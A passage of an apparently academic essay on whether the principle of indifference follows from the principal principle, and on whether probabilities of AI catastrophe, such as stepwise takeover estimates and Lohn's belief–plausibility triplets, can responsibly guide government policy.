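White started from a rule that most people follow without thinking. Suppose you know that your friend lives on a street where 30% of the houses have a burglar alarm, and you have no other evidence about whether hers does. Your credence that it has one should be 0.3. In general, if you know what proportion of a group has some feature, and nothing else that bears on whether a particular member has it, your credence that the member has it should equal that proportion.

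He then applied the rule to propositions. Let p be a sentence in a language you can't read. Exactly one of p and not-p is true, so you know that half the members of this pair are true, and you have no other evidence about which one is. By the rule, your credence in p should be 1/2. The same reasoning gives a credence of 1/n in each of n possibilities if exactly one is true and your evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

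It is doubtful whether the rule covers groups like this. Unlike the houses, which form a street whether or not you ask about alarms, p and not-p are a group only because you put them together. If not-p divides into three separate possibilities, p also belongs to a group of four with one true member, and the rule seems to give p a credence of 1/4. White can answer that the rule applies only when your evidence favours no member over another. He then needs to explain when complete ignorance meets that condition.

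### Borrowing a chance from another event

*The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* (Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, 2015) starts from an event whose chance you know and links it to a different event that may have no chance.

Let X say that the chance of A is x, and let E be your other evidence. Evidence is a "defeater" if it should move your credence in A away from x. Let F be a proposition you know nothing about, which need not have a chance. Write XE for "X and E are both true", and A ↔ F for "A and F are both true or both false". Hawthorne and colleagues rely on two conditions:

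- Condition 1: if E is not a defeater, and if XE "contains no information that renders F relevant to A", then EF is not one either.
- Condition 2: if E is not a defeater, and if XE "contains no information relevant to F", then E(A ↔ F) is not one either.

In their example, you know only that the a-test has a 0.8 chance of coming out positive. If you hear that an unrelated f-test was positive, you should still be 0.8 confident of a positive a-test. They think this also holds if you hear instead that the two tests gave the same result, because you have no idea what the f-test showed.

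Now let f be your credence in F, given X and E. By Condition 1, learning F would leave your credence in A at x, so A and F are independent for you. Your credence that both are true is xf, and your credence that both are false is (1 − x)(1 − f). If you learn A ↔ F, only these two cases remain, and your credence in A becomes

xf / (xf + (1 − x)(1 − f))

By Condition 2, this must still equal x. As long as x is not 0, we can divide both sides by x and rearrange:

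f = xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)

2f(1 − x) = 1 − x

As long as x is not 1, it follows that f = 1/2. Since X and E contain nothing relevant to F, your credence in F without them should also be 1/2.

No other value works. For example, if you began with a credence of 0.1 in a positive f-test, your credence would be 0.08 in two positives and 0.18 in two negatives. Learning that the results matched would then lower your credence in a positive a-test from 0.8 to about 0.31.

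The argument applies only if F is contingent (neither necessarily true nor necessarily false) and "atomic" (not built out of simpler propositions). Without the second restriction, it would contradict itself. For any two atomic propositions B and C, exactly one of "B and C", "B and not C", "C and not B" and "neither" is true, so our credences in the four must add up to 1, but a credence of 1/2 in each would add up to 2. Hawthorne and colleagues also consider the proposition that an unseen dog called Fido is exploding. A credence of 1/2 would be absurd here, but they point out that Condition 2 does not apply, because we know how rarely dogs explode.

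They conclude that a Bayesian should accept both principles or neither. They think the same argument works against anyone who rejects indifference but defers to an authority's opinion or to her own future opinion.

### What a shared truth value tells you

Most critics accept the algebra and reject Condition 2. In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew (2017) asks which independent account of admissibility, if any, the two conditions follow from. He proposes an account, based on Isaac Levi's work, on which evidence is admissible for A if every possible chance function makes it independent of A. On this account, Condition 2 is false. Suppose that A and F are independent on one possible chance function, with chances of 0.8 and 0.1. The chance of A given A ↔ F is then 0.31 rather than 0.8, by the same sum as before.

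In a blog post with the same title, Pettigrew takes F to be the proposition that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. Before you have any evidence, its chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose you begin 90% confident that the chance is 0.1 and 10% confident that it is 0.9. By the expected-chance rule, your credence in F is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which is well below 1/2 even though you have deferred to chance throughout.

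Alternatively, Hawthorne and colleagues may treat the conditions as part of what admissibility means, on the ground that the conditions are intuitively right. Pettigrew replies that the intuition behind Condition 2 supports it just as well for complex propositions, where the condition leads to contradictions.

*The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable* (Landes, Wallmann and Williamson, 2021) defends the argument on the grounds that the narrower claim may still be true when a generalisation of it fails. It also objects that Levi's account makes the principal principle too weak. For example, a windsurfer might know that a coin in Quito is fair and that high tide at her local beach tomorrow is at 8:51. On Pettigrew's view, she could still be 99% confident of heads if she began with enough credence in chance functions that connect Quito coins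 with tides.

That would be a ridiculous opinion, and the objection partly succeeds. But we can rule out that opinion by requiring that unrelated facts be irrelevant to the coin, which is roughly Condition 1. The windsurfer has not learned that the coin will land heads if and only if some unknown proposition is true, so her case doesn't support Condition 2.

Michael Titelbaum and Casey Hart criticize Condition 2 with an example in which you know what proportion of cars have polished antennae but nothing about how many have polished fins. They say the condition implies that you should assume fins are polished on cars with polished antennae exactly as often as they are unpolished on the other cars. Landes and colleagues reply that this confuses credences with proportions. Being 50% confident that an experiment will succeed does not imply that half of such experiments succeed.

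They are right about that, but even as a rule about credences Condition 2 is very strong. It requires

P(F | A) = P(not-F | not-A)

If A and F are independent, the left side is f and the right side is 1 − f. Condition 2 therefore requires that f = 1 − f, and the argument gives no reason to accept this to anyone who doubts the principle of indifference. Landes and colleagues answer that any exact credence is an equally substantial commitment, and that the only way to avoid one is to use a framework such as imprecise probability. Joyce already uses imprecise probability, and accepts that learning A ↔ F would dilate your credence in A, as in White's coin puzzle, which uses the same kind of biconditional.

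Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, argue that the principal principle does not yield equal credences under ignorance. They derive f = 1/2 without mentioning chance. Their derivation requires only that your credence in A is neither 0 nor 1 and stays the same when you learn E, when you learn both E and F, and when you learn both E and A ↔ F. That credence could be a hunch that a colleague will resign. They suspect that Hawthorne and colleagues assumed indifference from the start, because assuming independence when we don't know whether it holds is very like assuming a probability of 1/2 when we don't know the probability.

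The critics also describe credences that violate Condition 2. Given X and E, a person has a credence of 2/5 that A and F are both false, and 1/5 in each of the three other combinations. Her credence in A is 2/5, which matches the chance, and her credence in F is 2/5 with or without X and E. Yet if she learns that A and F have the same truth value, her credence in A drops to 1/3. Landes and colleagues respond, correctly, that the principal principle and the two conditions together guarantee the independence the proof needs, but the critics dispute Condition 2.

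Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, describe a person who obeys the principal principle but has no credence of 1/2 in any proposition. She considers three possible worlds, a, b and c, and gives them credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In worlds a and b, the chance of a is 1/3 and the chance of b is 2/3. In world c, the chance of c is 1. Given the chances that hold in a and b, her credence in a is 1/7 divided by 3/7, or 1/3, which matches the chance of a. Her other conditional credences also match the chances. Her credence in any proposition is a whole number of sevenths, so it is never 1/2. A defender could say that she violates Condition 2. Wroński and colleagues reply that this would only confirm that the principal principle does not imply indifference by itself.

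### Two goats

The best case for Condition 2 is that it sounds right in ordinary examples. Landes and colleagues ask you to imagine that you are a goat farmer and that your next goat, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. If you learn that another goat has escaped, you should still be 0.7 confident that Ashley will be brown. Now suppose you learn instead that Ashley and another goat, Francis, are identical twins, so that Ashley is brown exactly if Francis is. They say your credence should stay at 0.7 if you have no other evidence about Francis. Lewis supported the principal principle in the same way, so they think anyone who trusts his method should trust theirs.

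The answer about the twins is hard to dispute, but it may have little to do with Condition 2. Twins share their genes, so whatever gives Ashley a 0.7 chance of being brown gives Francis the same chance, and you would already expect them to match. A farmer who thinks this way is 0.7 confident that Francis is brown, and had no reason to start at 1/2. A better test would link Ashley's colour to something unrelated to goats, such as the sentence you can't read. It is far from obvious that ordinary standards would then require you to stay at 0.7. Landes and colleagues suggest that experiments could show which standards people really share, but a questionnaire they answered themselves can't show this.

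### When indifference and chance conflict

Gallow goes further than these critics and argues that deferring to chance is incompatible with a strong form of indifference, in which you begin by giving equal credence to every complete description of the world and its chances.

Suppose someone will toss a coin once, and its chance of heads might be 60%. Two of the complete descriptions are "the chance is 60% and it lands heads" and "the chance is 60% and it lands tails". If you give them equal credence, your credence in heads, given a 60% chance, is 0.5, but the principal principle requires 0.6.

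The conflict depends on what chances are. If chances were just frequencies, a coin tossed once would have a chance of 0 or 1 of landing heads, and neither description would be possible. Gallow argues against combining strong indifference with anti-Humean theories, on which chances are more than a summary of what happens and a fair coin could land heads every time. Many philosophers find that natural, and Gallow notes that even those who, like Lewis, take chances to summarise events will often have to allow such possibilities.

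Imprecise credences do not remove the conflict. If you defer to chance, your credence in "the chance of heads is 0.6 and the coin lands heads" can't be higher than 0.6, so it can't cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

You could avoid the conflict by spreading your credence evenly over what happens and not over the chances, but then you couldn't learn about ravens. If every pattern of black and non-black ravens is equally probable, your credence that the hundredth raven is black is still 1/2 after you have seen 99 black ones. Gallow also sees no good reason to exempt chances, because the arguments from caution apply equally to chances and ravens.

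The result does not directly refute Hawthorne and colleagues, who derive a credence of 1/2 in each atomic proposition. This is weaker than equal credence in every complete description, since you could be 50% confident that each raven is black and still expect ravens to resemble one another. The result is also compatible with White's version, because he counts reasons that do not come from experience as evidence, and a 60% chance is a reason to expect heads. The conflict is more awkward for Pettigrew, who appears to accept both principles, according to Gallow's earlier draft, *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*. Williamson avoids the conflict by rejecting the principal principle as a rule about initial credences. He holds only that once you learn a chance, your credence should match it.

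### The mystery square

The oldest objection to the principle of indifference is that its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In White's example, you know only that a square's sides are no longer than two feet. Their length may lie between 0 and 1 foot or between 1 and 2, and you have no reason to favour either, so your credence that the sides are shorter than one foot should be 1/2. But the area may lie between 0 and 1 square foot, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, and you have no reason to favour any of these either, so your credence that the area is less than one square foot should be 1/4. The sides are shorter than one foot exactly when the area is less than one square foot, so the principle gives two different credences for the same proposition.

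White thinks we make the mistake before we apply the principle of indifference. Suppose your evidence supported both ranges of length equally and all four ranges of area equally. Then it would support an area between 1 and 2 exactly as much as an area between 0 and 1, which is the same as a length between 0 and 1. It would support that length exactly as much as a length between 1 and 2, which is the same as an area between 1 and 4. So your evidence would support an area between 1 and 2 as strongly as an area between 1 and 4, although the wider range includes the narrower one and two more possibilities. That is absurd whatever your credences are. White concludes that your evidence can't be symmetrical in both ways, even if you can't tell which symmetry it lacks.

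This is a good defence of the principle, but it makes the principle much harder to use, because you can't apply it until you know which symmetry is real. A critic can also argue that being unable to say which of two possibilities the evidence supports more doesn't mean it supports them equally. The two may not be comparable on the evidence at all, in which case White's chain of equal comparisons can't start.

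The same problem arises for AI. If the minister divides the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe, indifference gives catastrophe a credence of 1/2. She might instead list four possibilities:

- nobody builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe;
- companies build it and keep it under control;
- they lose control of it, but the damage is limited;
- it causes a catastrophe.

Now catastrophe gets 1/4. If she divided the good outcomes further, until she had a hundred possibilities, catastrophe would get 1%, and she would reject the policy with the 2% threshold.

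Landes and colleagues say their argument avoids this problem because it compares only F with not-F, and each person's language settles which propositions are atomic. But "AI causes a catastrophe" may not be atomic. Suppose the minister's language describes it as three simpler events: companies build capable enough systems, the systems act against human interests, and nobody stops them. If she treats these as independent and has a credence of 1/2 in each, her credence in catastrophe is 1/8. If her colleague's language has a single word for the whole event, his credence is 1/2. Landes and colleagues accept that people with different languages may have different credences, and see little problem with that. But it is a serious drawback for a government, because its policy should not depend on the vocabulary of whoever drafts the question.

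### What would be left for AI risk

Even if Hawthorne and colleagues' argument succeeded and AI catastrophe counted as atomic, the minister should not conclude that its probability is 1/2. Their result is about propositions on which a person has no relevant evidence, and she has relevant evidence about AI, just as we have background knowledge about exploding dogs.

The argument would fix only her starting credence. If that was 1/2 and her evidence was 19 times as probable without a catastrophe as with one, she would end at 5% and adopt the invented policy. If the evidence was 99 times as probable, she would end at 1% and reject it. The argument does not supply these ratios, so she would have to defend them by talking about AI. A colleague with a credence of 0.001 would have to do the same, because he would need evidence 999 times as probable without a catastrophe as with one. He could no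 longer say that he had simply started from a different opinion.

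## The case against using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy

If the minister and her colleague have to defend their credences by talking about AI, they need reasons that could persuade someone who is unconvinced. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no forecaster can give such reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction.

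They object to using these particular forecasts in policy because the forecasts are extremely unreliable and nobody has justified them, which could in theory change. They don't think it is wrong in principle to give a unique event a probability. They also have no objection to such forecasts as academic work, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A follower of Savage could agree with all of this and still act on her own credence in her private life.

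### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a model, or by asking him to trust her judgement.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20% or so, which the insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that when no country had ever left the euro, a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people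 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether we would lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

Critics admit that the difference is one of degree and that history offers qualitative lessons, so calling the comparisons worthless is an exaggeration. But a minister whose policy has a threshold of 2% needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below it. The fact that no invention has wiped out humanity suggests a figure near zero, while the extinction of many species after humans arrived suggests a much higher one. She can't tell from the historical record which comparison to use.

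We can deduce a probability when we have a reliable model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, which lets them extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption were right, we still would not know whether we could control the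 result.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps can look like deduction. A reader of AI as Normal Technology who thinks the risk is low listed five things that would all have to happen: someone builds AI with general human abilities; powerful AI agents arrive before it becomes easy to make them share our goals; the attempt to make them share our goals fails; such agents are able to take over; and no well-behaved AI stops them. He gave these steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, probabilities of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%. Multiplied together they come to

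0.95 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, at which the minister should reject the invented policy. If she doubled only the third and fifth figures, to 40% and 30%, she would get 3.7% and should adopt it. The multiplication is deductive, but the five numbers are judgements. Another reader objected that many companies are building many systems, so a chain that is improbable for any one of them may be much more probable for some of them. The exercise is still useful because a sceptic can see which step he rejects. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), two writers for the Breakthrough Journal who have spent their careers on environmental risk recommend much the same scrutiny of pathways and assumptions, though they distrust the numbers that people derive from them.

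The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and say that a forecaster who offers one still needs an inductive or deductive basis but has avoided explaining it. They add that informed people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude, even after months of trying to persuade one another. The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws the same conclusion in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), attributing the spread to our being "clueless". Such wide disagreement shows that many of the estimates must be badly off, but not that they are too high.

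### Can a good record take the place of reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons not to trust an unexplained forecast of extinction just because the forecaster has usually been right, though we often trust other forecasts on that basis. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe her, because her skill probably doesn't carry over. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction after the event, and even long-range forecasts of less extreme events take decades to check.

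Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on mathematical grounds that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events. In their example, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first, more accurate forecaster had the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, each would have to make around a trillion.

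The conclusion is too strong. In the example, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and the other 99 add noise. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either rule. A minister could therefore, in principle, find out whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk of dam failures or rare diseases. The earlier problem would remain, because a good record on dams may not carry over to AI.

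Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind has reason to report a figure near the top of it. Suppose she is 60% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% and 40% confident that it is 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 4%, although she thinks the lower figure is more likely to be right. They suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But 4% is exactly the credence she should have under the expected-chance rule, so anyone who accepts the principal principle should deny that it is inflated.

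### Who is owed a justification?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they would object to a government's acting on a forecast without an explanation, even if the forecaster's judgement were good. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give reasons, because anyone can ignore the odds, but nobody can ignore a law. A minister who acts on a probability therefore has to be able to explain it to the public, and her explanation has to come from the forecaster.

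This matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who rely on such models would have to give them up to avert a speculative danger, and they need not accept "a forecaster I trust says 5%" as a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but deliberately leave aside why forecasters might underestimate it.

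The burden of justification may not fall only on those who want to restrict AI. Véliz distrusts forecasts of catastrophe as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but she also told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008. A citizen could ask why companies may expose her to a danger because they believe it is small, when reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle does not settle this, because it covers only restrictions that the state imposes. Whether she is owed an answer depends on whether a government is responsible for the dangers it permits as well as the restrictions it imposes. On either view, a minister who cites a probability of catastrophe needs to give reasons as well, and so does an official who calls the risk negligible.

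*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), turns the principle into a sliding scale. A measure needs more justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The essay states explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted. On this scale, the case against regulating AI companies is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A company is not directly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model, so regulating it for that reason needs more justification. It plainly is responsible if it loses control of its own system, and then only the lack of past harm counts against a law passed in the normal way.

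In 2026 they republished the original essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they call current estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They add that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that Narayanan advises a panel that makes other forecasts about AI. In a follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept expected utility calculations for dangers such as pandemics, where they think the calculations show how little governments spend on preparation. They reject extending the method to extinction from AI. So they object more to the probabilities used in the calculations, and to the enormous values that some people attach to extinction, than to the method itself.

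### Declining to estimate

The minister still has to do something, as Price argued from the *Challenger* case. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and research on risks. If these policies are cheap enough, a minister can support them without deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%.

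Other policies don't allow this. The same essay says that encouraging competition and open models would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It still advises governments to pursue such policies cautiously and stay ready to change course. Suppose open models would bring benefits worth 10 units, on a scale where catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000. On an expected utility calculation, they are worth having only if they raise the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor would not make this calculation, since they think nobody can reliably quantify the benefits either. But it is hard to see why anyone would recommend open models without thinking the added danger fairly small. As one commenter on AI as Normal Technology wrote, "Any choice of how to prioritize those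 will reflect a decision about likelihood".

Other commenters made the related complaint that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probabilities. They also come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold at about 0.015%. They tell the story to show that people understand the same figure very differently, and it does. But people also disagree about what "negligible" means, and the 15% figure at least made the size of the disagreement clear.

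They can answer that a rough view about which dangers are small is easier to defend in public than a point estimate and is enough for many decisions. As with Price's argument, having to choose gives the minister no reason to trust any particular forecast.

One commenter challenged the demand for reference classes and theories in a different way. Suppose we had very reliable but unspecific information that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years. We would have no past cases and hardly any theory, yet it would be absurd not to prepare. The example counts against the view that ignorance is a reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor also reject that view. It is weaker when applied to AI, because the aliens' arrival is given in the example, while people still disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is coming.

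Forecasts also make people accountable. An official who says that catastrophe is "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, whereas one who gives probabilities for events that might lead up to it can turn out to be wrong. Suppose that an adviser who is alarmed about AI gives a 60% probability to a major accident of a certain kind by 2030, and a relaxed adviser gives it 2%. A minister starts with 10% credence in the alarmed adviser's view and 90% in the relaxed adviser's. If the accident happens, her credence in the alarmed adviser's view should rise to about 77%. If it doesn't, it should fall to about 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They favour forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, and think a good record on such questions is evidence of skill at them, but they would deny that it is evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. An adviser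 could be right about accidents and wrong about whether we would survive a much worse one, so his record on accidents tests only part of his view.

A headline probability is also hard to use in policy because it already reflects the precautions people are expected to take. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology gave the example of asteroids. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid on course to hit us, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be silly to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. For asteroids, we can avoid this problem by estimating the risk with no human intervention, but we can't do that for AI, which exists only because people build it and which companies try to make controllable anyway because customers want products that work.

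The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because expected utility theory doesn't need a baseline without human action. It needs the probability of catastrophe given each policy. But a published estimate usually mixes these together. Suppose a forecaster says 1.6% and thinks it equally likely that the government will adopt the invented policy, which halves the risk, or will not. If x is her probability without the policy, then

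0.5x + 0.5(x/2) = 0.016

so x is about 2.1%. A minister who used the headline figure would reject a policy that the forecaster's own opinions support.

### A die with three hidden faces

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to stop relying on these numbers, but Andrew Lohn would rather policymakers asked for more of them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not separate randomness from ignorance. He thinks ignorance is by far the larger part of our uncertainty about AI.

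Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces are blank, so the probability of rolling a star is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen, one in three of which has a star, you will estimate the probability at 1/3.

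Lohn records such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the degree of certainty that the event will happen, N the degree of certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance that remains. The three add up to 1. For the die the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The last formula leaves ignorance out, which is reasonable if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but nothing in the example supports this. If you gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star, you would expect 2.5 stars in all and put the probability at 5/12. The formula can also give absurd results. Someone with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.2, 0, 0.8], would have to give catastrophe a probability of 1. Belief and Plausibility don't have this fault, and for the die they match the ends of the range that an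 imprecise credence would have.

The triplets are most useful for showing how much a single number can hide. Lohn takes a figure of 0.25 for extinction by 2100, which a group of forecasters worried about AI had given, and shows two triplets that both produce it:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

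Forecasters with either triplet think their evidence is three to one against extinction, but the one with the upper triplet thinks she knows everything relevant, while the one with the lower triplet thinks she knows almost nothing. A minister would want to know which forecaster was speaking, since the second might change her mind completely after a year of research.

Lohn also shows that people whose probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could agree about the evidence for it. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, but Belief is 0.0005 in both. Such people would disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the real sceptics and worriers are like this, because nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers ask every expert how strong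 the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

### Adding up experts

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. To combine their opinions, an analyst must first decide how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%. If he counts these as ignorance, neither expert has offered any evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 1. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.32.

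If he counts the remainders as evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly conflict. He multiplies their figures to get 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement that it will happen and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's points against it. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03 for catastrophe, 0.68 against it and 0.29 uncommitted. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives 0.042 for catastrophe, 0.958 against it and nothing uncommitted. Belief in catastrophe is then lower than either expert's figure, because each has independently supplied strong evidence against it.

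If the analyst thinks the experts are only 30% reliable, he multiplies each expert's C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. If they have read the same papers but disagree about them, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their figures and gives something like an average.

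| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

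Two opinions that sounded almost alike have produced Beliefs from 0.03 to 0.32 and Plausibilities from 0.042 to 1. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and he cites paradoxes that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh discussed. To see how one arises, suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will do no harm and 1% certain that it will do limited damage, while another is 99% certain of extinction and 1% certain of limited damage. Limited damage is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely.

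He also concedes that experts who state Belief and Plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and that their answers may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He thinks the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly about risk. His two questions serve that purpose, and a minister could ask them without using the combination rules.

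But the answers don't determine what she should do. Suppose her triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and she is considering the invented policy with its threshold of 2%. She should reject it if she acts on Belief, which is 0.1%, but adopt it if she acts on Plausibility, which is 99.7%, or on the probability of 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for evidence before restrictions resembles acting on Belief, while a very cautious minister might prefer Plausibility. Lohn notes that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage more aggressive policies, but he gives no rule for deciding when it should. High Plausibility alone can't justify a policy, because almost any disaster that nobody has studied has a Plausibility close to 1.

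## Whether an AI catastrophe has an objective chance

Lohn thinks most of our uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, not randomness. If a catastrophe by 2100 has an objective chance, then part of what the minister doesn't know is the value of that chance, and the expected-chance rule applies. If it has none, the principal principle doesn't determine her credence. Whether it has one depends on what chances are, and philosophers disagree about that.

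### Frequencies

On the simplest theory, chances are actual frequencies. The period up to 2100 will happen only once, so if it is the only case counted, the chance of a catastrophe in it is 1 if one happens and 0 if none does. This is so whether or not determinism is true, because a frequency depends only on which events happen. We can learn the chance only by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

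Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, thinks people exaggerate the defects of this theory. He is much harsher about the theory that chances are hypothetical frequencies, such as the proportion of catastrophes we would get if the century ran over and over. He calls that theory "metaphysically and epistemologically hopeless" unless its defenders can explain what makes one answer about the imaginary runs true. AI catastrophe illustrates the difficulty. If every rerun starts from exactly the same state and determinism is true, they all end the same way, and the frequency is again 0 or 1. If the starting states differ slightly, the frequency depends on which differences we allow, such as whether the same people run the AI companies, and nothing in the actual world determines which to allow.

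### Propensities

If chances are propensities, the set-up with a tendency to produce AI catastrophe would be something like the whole present state of the world. If nature is indeterministic, catastrophe by 2100 might have a propensity of 7% today, and this could rise or fall as companies build new systems and governments pass laws. If determinism is true, the present state allows only one future, and the propensity has always been 0 or 1. Even under indeterminism, the propensity could be extremely close to 0 or 1 if quantum events hardly ever affect what companies and governments do.

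Nobody could measure a propensity for AI catastrophe, because we have only one world to observe, whereas we can count decays in a large sample of radium. Hoefer thinks that even radium is a problem for believers in propensities, because their arguments that statistics are a reliable guide to propensities are all invalid, and usually circular. Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, also asks what determines which outcome a set-up produces on a given occasion when it can produce either of two, and why the results of separate trials build up in the right proportions. A believer can answer that nothing determines the single outcome and that the right proportions are merely very probable. That is a reasonable answer about radium, where we can at least see the proportions. With AI catastrophe, we could see only whether it happened.

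### The best summary of history

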